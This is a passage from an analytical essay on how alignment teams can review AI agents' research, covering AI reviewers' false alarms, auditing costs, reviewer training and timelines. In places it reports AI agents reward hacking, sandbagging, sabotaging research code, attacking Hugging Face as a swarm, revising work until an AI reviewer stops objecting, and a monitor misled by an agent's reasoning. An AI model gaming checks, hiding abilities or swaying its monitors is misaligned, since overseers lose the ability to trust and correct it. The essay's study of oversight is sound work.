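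### Deciding whether a flag matters

Of the 260 complaints about the AI reviewers, the most common, with 54, was that they lacked knowledge of the field's norms. For example, one comment from GPT-5.2 was that a particle physics paper gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such material internally and nobody expects them to publish it. Another 46 complaints were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

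People at AAAI had similar complaints. Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors, reviewers and committee members, asking them to rate AI and human reviews, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest lead was 0.67 points on a five-point scale, for identifying technical errors. But respondents thought the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues and made more technical errors than the human reviews did. In written comments, the most frequent criticism was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Among reviewers and committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. These are the opinions of people who chose to answer, and many of the authors had a stake in the verdict.

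The conference's own test with planted errors supports this. The system caught 76% of errors in correctness and 75% of those in the evaluations, but only 45% of errors about significance, such as how a paper's contribution compares with earlier work. The pass devoted to significance had caught 53% of these, but the system dropped some of its findings when it combined everything into one review. An auditor who reads only the final AI review won't see those findings, so the notes from each pass would be worth keeping.

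Even experts often disagree about how significant a comment is. When two scientists rated the same comments in Kim and colleagues' study, they agreed 86% of the time on whether a comment was correct, but only 60% of the time on which of three levels of significance it deserved. A drill can therefore teach reviewers to recognise false flags more easily than to rank true ones. Ranking may be harder still in alignment research, which has few settled norms.

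Software security has more experience with sorting AI systems' findings. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), Peter Stöckli, a security researcher at GitHub, explains that an AI agent may flag a piece of code because it can execute commands. If the library exists to execute commands, that ability is a feature. It is an exploitable vulnerability only if it is an unintended side effect and untrusted data can reach the code. A researcher on Stöckli's team checks whether each bug is real and whether it is worth reporting, and both checks depend on knowing what the software is for.

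### The hours that flags take

Checking an AI's findings can cost far more than producing them. SC Media's *AI security’s cost bottleneck isn’t tokens* describes a test in which the firm Contrast Security had Claude Sonnet 4.6 scan 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Contrast calculated that an engineer who spent half an hour on each would cost about $128,000. The half-hour is an assumption, and Contrast sells security software, so it has a reason to make AI scanning look expensive. But the developers of curl, a widely used program, have no such interest, and they also rejected most of what a scan reported. Claude Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, and after a few hours' work the developers decided that only one was real, and that it was minor.

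*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) provides the evidence closest to the problem of reviewing agents' research. It tested several models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, on logs of AI agents doing software and research tasks, which METR had collected and had people label for misbehaviour. The models looked for reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) and sandbagging (hiding an ability by deliberately doing badly). At a threshold where 5% of innocent logs raised a false alarm, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Natural cases of sandbagging might be harder to catch, because most of those in the test were artificial: METR's researchers had typically told a model to sabotage its task and then edited that instruction out of its reasoning.

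Most logs contain no cheating, so false alarms can still outnumber real catches, as they did for the human reviewer of mostly sound research. Suppose the hypothetical team of ten runs agents that produce 1,000 logs a week, 30 of which contain cheating. An AI auditor that catches 98% of the cheating would flag about 29 of the 30, along with about 49 logs that contain none. At half an hour per flag, someone would spend 39 hours a week sorting them, almost half of the 80 hours the team sets aside for all its reviewing. With 10,000 logs a week, the sorting would take 390 hours. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news item about the study, gives a similar proportion, with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

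The team could make the auditor less sensitive, but the auditor would then miss more cheating. Hall and Thompson found that trying to catch every real problem produced more and more false alarms. They conclude that the models they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

An estimate of that kind needs far less human work. If the team knows the auditor's two error rates, it can work out the true share of bad logs from the share that the auditor flags:

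true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example the auditor flags 78 logs in 1,000, so the true share is (7.8% − 5%) ÷ (98% − 5%), or about 3%. Nobody has to open the 78 logs, but people have to label a sample of logs first to measure the error rates, and repeat this when the agents change. A small error in those rates can change the estimate a good deal. If the true false alarm rate were 6%, the estimate would fall to about 2%. The method suits questions such as how often agents cheat, but it can't be used to check whether the one experiment on which a safety assessment depends is sound.

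### Trusting an AI reviewer too much

A tired reviewer with 78 flags to sort may start accepting or dismissing them all. Ignored alarms are a familiar problem in hospitals. According to the blogger Voss, between 85% and 99% of alarms from patient monitors are false or need no action, and nurses stop responding to them. Reviewers can also pass a paper just because the AI reviewer found nothing serious.

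People can easily underestimate how many flaws they will miss if they assume that whatever an AI reviewer didn't flag is sound. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 71% of the flaws in a set of papers, and a careful person would catch 60% of the rest. Together they catch 88%. If the person relaxes after reading the AI report and catches only 20% of the rest, the total falls to 77%. If the person also wrongly dismisses one in ten of the AI reviewer's correct flags, it falls to 70%, slightly worse than the AI reviewer alone. These figures are invented, and 60% is probably too high, since flaws that an AI reviewer misses may be hard for people to find too.

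AI reviewers can also trust an agent's account of its work too much. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) discusses a report by Anthropic, which had used an AI monitor to search more than 140,000 transcripts for security incidents. Claude's written reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it saw that reasoning and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. Some of the extra flags may have been false alarms, but Claude's reasoning had evidently changed the monitor's judgments.

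METR's investigators had the same problem when they studied an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000. METR (2026) calls these assistants "often-unreliable". As Hall and Thompson recount, the investigators warned that one model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They also said that the assistants' biases had probably influenced their own impressions, and that their methods would not have worked if the assistants had been deceptive. Redwood Research found that neither models nor people assisted by models reliably caught deliberate sabotage in research code.

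At AAAI, only 14% of reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 56% said it had not. But people are bad at noticing when they rely too much on AI, and respondents worried that AI reviews could mislead decision-makers and that reviewers would gradually lose their skill. They also feared that authors would write to please the AI reviewer. An agent can do this much faster than a human author by revising a draft until the AI reviewer stops objecting, which leaves only the flaws that the reviewer can't detect.

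A laboratory can guard against some over-reliance on AI reports by having people record their own verdict before they see the report, as the alignment journal plans to do. AI reviewers should also examine an agent's actions and raw results before they read its explanation. To test for over-reliance, the organiser of a drill could give reviewers an AI report with a few false flags added and some of the planted flaws left out. The share of false flags that reviewers accept measures one kind of over-reliance. To measure the other, the organiser could compare how many of the omitted flaws reviewers find with and without the report.

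### Field knowledge or skill in sorting flags

AI review changes the auditor's job more than it removes the need for an auditor. A laboratory could appoint specialists to sort the problems that AI reviewers flag. These specialists would learn each AI reviewer's tendencies and work through its output quickly. Or the laboratory could rely on researchers who know the field deeply and treat the AI report as one more opinion.

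Sorting specialists would have some advantages. Someone who handles 78 flags a week will soon learn that a particular model tends to overlook material in appendices, and can check for that first. But AI systems are taking over this part of the work. Ng, in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, writes that HackenProof, which collects reports of security flaws, lets AI sort 70% of them without human help and aims for 85% by the end of 2026. Its competitor HackerOne has AI agents close spam, duplicates and other clear cases, which presumably leaves the less clear ones to its human sorting team. HackerOne has also enlarged that team, so automation has not yet made people unnecessary there.

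Models can already imitate an expert's sorting to some extent. When Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rate review comments, it agreed with the scientists 88% of the time on whether a comment was correct, about as often as the scientists agreed with one another. But most comments were correct, so a judge that approved everything would also have scored well. The model agreed with the scientists on a comment's significance 57% of the time.

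The work that AI reviewers leave undone mostly requires knowledge of the field, for example to notice that a control experiment is missing, that an objection is true but doesn't matter, or that a test of honesty measures something else. These results therefore favour the researcher with deep field knowledge over the specialist in sorting flags, although none of the studies compared the two directly. A junior colleague or another model can do simple checks, such as whether a supposedly missing passage is in the appendix. The researcher should see the flags that survive these checks, and should also read some papers that the AI reviewers did not flag, because nobody else will find the problems they missed.

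## How to divide hours between producing and reviewing

Researchers who check AI reviewers' flags and also read the papers those reviewers passed have less time for their own research. How much time a team should spend on review depends on how often agents' results are flawed, how many flaws its reviewers catch, and how much harm a flawed result does once the team believes it. The small model below illustrates how these quantities combine, using invented numbers because nobody has measured them for alignment research.

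### What one review is worth

Suppose the team uses every result that its reviewer passes and discards every result that the reviewer flags. On average, a reviewed result is then worth:

(1 − p)(1 − f)V − p(1 − d)L

Here p is the share of results that are flawed, f is the reviewer's false alarm rate, and d is the detection rate. V is the value of a sound result, and L is the loss from accepting a flawed one. The first half of the formula is the value of the sound results that pass review, and the second half is the loss from the flawed results that pass.

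Let V, the value of one sound result, be 1 unit. Suppose 30% of results are flawed, the false alarm rate is 10%, and accepting a flawed result does 5 units of harm, perhaps because other agents build on it. If the reviewer catches 40% of the flaws, a reviewed result is worth 0.63 − 0.90, or −0.27, on average, and the team would be better off using none of the agents' results. If the reviewer catches 70%, the average is 0.63 − 0.45, or +0.18. The break-even detection rate is 58%.

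Suppose that training raises a reviewer's detection rate from 40% to 70% but takes time in which that person could have produced 30 units of research. At one unit a week, that is 30 weeks of work. Without the training, the team would accept nothing and gain nothing, so each trained review adds 0.18 units. These gains make up for the lost research after 30 ÷ 0.18, or about 167 reviews.

A dedicated auditor on the hypothetical team of ten does 200 reviews a year and makes up for the training in ten months. A part-timer or a researcher on rotation does 40 a year and needs more than four years. On these numbers, the team should train two people and let the other eight produce. But if a 3-unit course worked equally well, even a part-timer would make up for it in about five months, and the team could train everyone. Rotation would then look attractive, because it keeps reviewers in touch with research.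 In this example, an auditor whose detection rate fell from 70% to 58% after too long away from research would be worth nothing to the team.

The team could also skip the training and send each result to several untrained reviewers, accepting it only if all of them pass it. With four reviewers who each catch 40% of the flaws, a result is worth about 0.27 units, or 0.07 per review. Pairs of trained reviewers would achieve 0.43 per result, or 0.22 per review. Compared with this option, training adds 0.15 units per review, and making up for the training takes longer, about 200 reviews. These figures assume that reviewers miss different flaws, which Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to doubt. If two trained reviewers always miss the same flaws, the second adds only false alarms and lowers the value per result from 0.18 to 0.12.

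### How the stakes change the answer

The table varies the loss from accepting a flawed result and keeps the other numbers fixed, with one reviewer per result. Where a review has negative value, the team accepts nothing and gets 0 instead.

| Loss from a flawed result (L) | Value with 40% detection | Value with 70% detection | Gain from training, per review | Reviews needed to repay 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
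| 1 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 333 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 167 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 95 |
| 5 | −0.27 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 167 |
| 7 | −0.63 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| 10 | −1.17 | −0.27 | 0 | Never |

Training reviewers is worth most when a flawed result does moderate harm. When the harm is small, it hardly matters who reviews. With a loss of 1, the team would get 0.40 units per result by accepting everything unread, and untrained review raises this only to 0.45, so part-timers can review such work or it can go unreviewed. When the harm is great, even a trained reviewer misses too many flaws for the team to rely on a single verdict. With a loss of 10, two trained reviewers who miss different flaws would raise the value to about 0.30 units per result, whereas two untrained ones would leave it at −0.51.

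The loss from a flawed result, L, can be much higher than 10 units when the result supports the decision to deploy a model. If 30% of results are flawed and reviewers raise false alarms 10% of the time, a lone reviewer must detect a fraction 1 − 2.1/L of the flawed results to break even. That is 97.9% for a loss of 100 units and 99.8% for a loss of 1,000. Medical reviewers with a day's training caught about a third of planted errors. No plausible amount of training would raise that rate enough, so a laboratory should not let such a decision depend on one result that one person has read. It can use its best reviewers to choose which experiments to repeat and to look for independent evidence.

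The share of flawed results also matters, and it varies by type of task. Suppose it is 5%, which might be realistic for agents working towards a benchmark, and L is again 5. An unread result is worth 0.70 units, and one that an untrained reviewer has judged is worth 0.705, because false alarms waste almost as much as caught flaws save. Training adds 0.075 per review and breaks even after 400 reviews. Flaws are probably much more common in open-ended research. If 60% of papers are flawed, a paper is worth −0.54 even after a trained reviewer has judged it, and two independent trained reviewers barely bring the value above zero.

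The model treats all sound results as equally valuable, but their value varies. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, one participant said research ideas have a "long tail", with most mediocre and a few mattering a great deal. Two others thought that AI systems could easily produce many ideas and that telling the bad ones from the good was harder. If these participants are right, a team gains more from reviewing the few results that could change its plans than from covering everything equally.

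Training may also raise detection by much less than 30 percentage points. The day of training at the *BMJ* raised it by about six. With a loss of 5, moving a reviewer from 40% to 46% achieves nothing, because the team should still reject everything. Moving one from 55% to 61% crosses the break-even point and makes each review worth 0.045 units. That researcher gives up about 0.2 units to spend a day training and recovers them after five reviews. With a loss of 2, where untrained review is already worthwhile, six points add 0.036 units per review wherever the reviewer starts, so recovering the 0.2 units takes six reviews. A team should therefore find out how good its reviewers are before deciding what training to give them.

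All these figures assume that training does not change the false alarm rate. If that rate doubled to 20% while detection rose from 40% to 70%, it would take about 273 reviews, rather than 167, to make up for the training in the main example. If the false alarm rate rose to 36%, the training would have no benefit.

### When agents produce more

The division of hours also depends on how much researcher time it takes to get a result from the agents. Suppose each result takes c hours to produce and r hours to review. If the team uses only results it has reviewed, it gets the most from its hours by producing exactly as many as it can review, so reviewing should take up this share of the team's time:

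r ÷ (c + r)

The team of ten has 20,000 working hours a year, and a review takes ten hours. The table shows what happens as agents need less direction.

| Researcher hours to produce a result | Best share of time for review | Results produced and reviewed per year | Reviews per person if everyone shares the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 400 | 40 |
| 10 | 50% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 71% | 1,429 | 143 |

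The team now spends a fifth of its time on review, which is the right share if each result takes a researcher a full week to produce. If agents cut this to four hours and the team still reviews for one day a week, it will produce 4,000 results a year but review only 400. Spending 71% of its time on review would more than triple the number of results it can use.

At that point, reviewing takes everyone on the team more than half the week, so nobody is a part-time reviewer in the usual sense. The case for concentrating training on two people also weakens, because each of the ten would do 143 reviews a year and make up for 30 units of training in 14 months instead of four years. A large flow of results is therefore a reason to train more people, whether or not they are called auditors.

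Training a researcher takes away less useful work when the team produces more results than it reviews. In a team that produces 4,000 results and reviews 400, a researcher who stops producing for ten weeks leaves 80 results unproduced, most of which the team wouldn't have reviewed anyway. The main loss is the reviews the trainee would have done, and the team can avoid much of it by scheduling the training in hours set aside for production.

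Jan Leike is less concerned about the need for human judgement. In *Alignment is not solved*, he suggests letting models try many ideas, including ones that a researcher with better taste would skip, then filtering the findings and having models replicate the most interesting ones many times. He also observes that his colleagues spend only a very small fraction of their alignment research time on decisions based on taste. But that fraction will grow if agents take over the engineering, just as the share for review grows in the table. Replication by models would remove many lucky results, which would reduce the share of flawed results that reach people, but it would not expose a test that measures the wrong thing.

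In an interview with the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the funder Coefficient Giving, described a dilemma in which people either check everything AI systems do, which slows the work down, or stop checking and give the systems the power to take over. A team can ease this dilemma by matching review to the stakes, with no human review for routine benchmark runs and two trained reviewers for a result that a safety assessment depends on.

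### How long the window lasts

Training a reviewer is worthwhile only if they have time to use it before AI becomes dangerously capable. Cotra thinks a superintelligence that nobody can control might, by default, arrive about 12 months after AI has automated AI research, though she also mentions windows of two or six years. The automation window is not quite the same interval, since it opens when AI can do much of alignment research, but her figures give an idea of how long it might last.

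The next table is again for one dedicated auditor, who does four reviews a week with a gain of 0.18 units per review. Training takes thirty weeks, during which the auditor does no reviews and one unit is lost each week. A year has fifty working weeks.

| Length of window | Net gain if training starts when the window opens | Net gain if training is complete by then |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | −25, with training unfinished | −12 |
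| 12 months | −16 | +6 |
| 2 years | +20 | +42 |

A laboratory needs about 17 months to break even if it waits for the window to open before training the auditor, but ten months if the auditor is already trained. A laboratory that expects the window to last a year should therefore run a course this long before the window opens or skip it. For reviewers close to the break-even point, a one-day drill is worthwhile in every row because the laboratory recovers the time spent within weeks.

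Cotra advises concentrating on work with quick results during a short window, but also starting early on preparations that take a long time and that AI systems could do little to speed up, such as stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment. Training auditors is probably one of these preparations, since a team can't get a year of feedback on real results in a month. The window is arguably already open, now that agents can devise training methods against known failures. Even if it is, a laboratory can still use drills to find its best current reviewers. Selecting someone who already detects 70% of the flaws takes days instead of thirty weeks.

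The length of the window is disputed. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, challenges forecasts that most alignment work will get done in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. According to the paper, these forecasts assume that alignment research is held back mainly by a lack of capable AI and will therefore speed up as AI improves. The paper calls this a critical error and argues that the main bottleneck is structural, because progress depends on building institutional capacity.

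If the paper is right, better agents won't produce a burst of useful alignment research in a laboratory that isn't ready to use it. Trained reviewers, and procedures that give them access and authority, are plausibly part of what such a laboratory lacks. The argument strengthens the case for investing early, but a laboratory could still have only 12 months before dangerous AI arrives, even if it is right to doubt that most alignment work will happen in that time.

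The window may also be longer if AI progress as a whole is slower. Carlsmith points out that difficulties in evaluating research can slow the automation of capabilities research too. He finds this only partly reassuring, because evaluation errors may matter less in other fields and the tools developed there may come too late to help alignment. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher on existential risk, told Rob Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion and that human-level general AI could easily be more than a decade away. Governments and companies could also lengthen the window on purpose. Rodriguez and Cox summarise an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposes a "Plan A" to replace the current race with roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development.

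A long window favours some kinds of early training. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asks which work is worth most when done early. Training qualifies if the improvement lasts and needs little upkeep, since people can use the skill for longer. Working on a specific problem too early is risky because people cannot yet see which problems will matter. Ord guessed that specific research done early might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. He was thinking of risks 25 to 35 years away, so the discount should be smaller now.

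Both points favour teaching auditors general habits first, such as asking what else could explain a result, then drilling them on the current agents' errors shortly before they start reviewing.

### Whether there are enough people to train

The model assumes that a team can find suitable people and that the research they give up is worth 30 units. Both assumptions look doubtful for senior researchers. In late 2025, MATS Research, a nonprofit that runs fellowships for people entering the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees described a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior person can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations hire mainly people who need little supervision and turn away promising candidates, even when they have the money to hire them.

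The interviewees thought automation had made this worse. Senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed and tell the AI how to fix it, while juniors often accept it uncritically and build on it until someone has to rewrite it all. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and demand for research taste and the ability to check AI's work to grow. They said research taste, which includes choosing promising directions and setting priorities without constant guidance, is perhaps the hardest skill to develop.

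MATS describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, and it chose whom to interview. As a training organisation, it also has an interest in reporting a shortage of trained people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring, likewise finds good pipelines for young researchers but too few senior researchers to mentor them. The two sources probably draw on some of the same organisations, so they provide weaker support than two independent surveys.

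The shortage means that training dedicated auditors takes more away from research. If a senior researcher stops mentoring for thirty weeks to train as an auditor, the juniors they would have supervised also produce less. If the total loss is 3 units a week, training loses 90 units, and in the main example it takes 500 reviews, or two and a half years of full-time auditing, to make up for it. Less research is lost when a junior trains, but the interviews suggest that juniors are the most likely to believe an agent's bad work. A team might therefore have seniors review part-time, in the few cases where their judgement matters most, and train juniors to do the checks that need patience more than experience.

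*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (David Africa, 2026) gives a stronger argument for investing in seniors. Africa sorts research tasks by how readily AI can take them over. He expected AI to run clearly specified experiments almost entirely on its own within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. He expects open-ended technical work, such as designing a new evaluation, to be automated next, followed by turning vague concerns into precise questions, and finally strategic judgement. He thinks an AI sparring partner might make researchers about twice as productive at formulating precise questions, but does not expect AI to replace their judgement within 18 months.

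Africa concludes that good direction becomes more valuable as execution gets easier. A researcher who chooses well among ten possible experiments gains more when agents can run the chosen one overnight. He thinks funders should stop paying for people who merely implement ideas, and spend heavily on researchers with good taste and on infrastructure that lets them direct many agents. This supports investing in judgement, but not necessarily in auditing as a separate job. If the same few people are best at choosing directions and at spotting invalid tests, every hour they spend reviewing is an hour they can't spend directing research. Part-time review by senior researchers would then be better, unless somebody shows that auditing can be taught to people who lack their taste.

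Africa has low confidence in his recommendation to hire many such researchers, and he calls the quantitative evidence about turning concerns into precise questions "thin". He also warns that progress could jump suddenly, because new ways of checking claims about alignment could make judgement easier to automate, and enough search and reasoning might be able to replace taste. On one of his indicators, a set of research-level mathematics questions called FrontierMath Tier 4, the best model solved 37.5% of the problems by March, up from about 10% a few months earlier. Mathematical answers are easy to check, so this is weak evidence about whether models can judge the validity of an honesty test, but a training plan that relies on human judgement staying scarce for 18 months should allow for a shorter period.

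### What a training programme could add

Starting with fellowships would add little expense because they already have the trainees' time. MATS takes about 100 fellows twice a year, and Ryan Kidd of MATS put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. Spread over a 12-week programme, that is $680 per working day. A two-day drill module would therefore use about $1,360 of the spending on each fellow, or $136,000 for a group of 100. The programme spends most of this money anyway, so the module would mainly mean two fewer days of research per fellow, plus the work of preparing the items.

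Two days leave room for six hours of practice with feedback and a ten-hour test of twenty short proposals, ten of them flawed. The programme could randomly assign half the fellows to practise before the test and the other half to practise afterwards. With 100 fellows, each half would judge 500 flawed items, enough in principle to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of flawed items caught. A year's intake would double that number and might reveal a rise from 30% to 36%. The programme would need somewhat larger samples than these, because each fellow's answers tend to resemble one another. It could still run this experiment, whereas no single safety team has enough reviewers to do so.

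The scores would also help with hiring. Organisations told MATS that they wanted structured evaluations from mentors, covering qualities such as research taste and independence, because ordinary academic references are all positive. These evaluations could include each fellow's detection rate and false alarm rate. A score from ten flawed items is too imprecise to rank fellows, but it might identify a few people worth testing further.

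A full auditor track would cost much more. Ten places at the usual MATS price come to $408,000 for 12 weeks, and trainees who rerun many experiments would need more computing time than the average fellow. MATS Research allows up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical tracks in its winter 2027 programme. A trainee who did four reviews a week would complete 48 in 12 weeks, slightly more than a part-timer on the team of ten does in a year. Several organisations told MATS that three-month fellowships are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who work well only under close supervision, and the same may be true of auditors. MATS has also planned a residency of one to two years for senior researchers, which would suit an auditor track better.

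Supervision would be the scarcest input. If each of ten trainees needs two hours a week from someone who can judge their reasoning, the track takes up half of a senior researcher's time. The programme could reduce this by using items with known answers and reserving supervisors for judgements that are less clear-cut.

Anthropic's fellowship gives a rough idea of what an auditor would cost. It pays $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, or roughly $380,000 a year. Two auditors would cost about $760,000 a year, though an experienced researcher on a laboratory salary would probably cost more. If the two auditors did 400 reviews a year, each review would cost $1,900, or about $1,000 without computing.

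Buying reviews from outside researchers would cost a similar amount. The new alignment journal expects to pay between $500 and $2,000 per review. *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?*, in Times Higher Education, describes a journal that pays only $100 a review and has attracted more than 500 registered reviewers. But for a ten-hour review, that is $10 an hour, which is unlikely to attract an expert who reruns the code. Since serious review costs about the same either way, a laboratory should choose between auditors and outside part-timers mainly by how many flaws each group catches and whether it can safely give outsiders the agents' logs.
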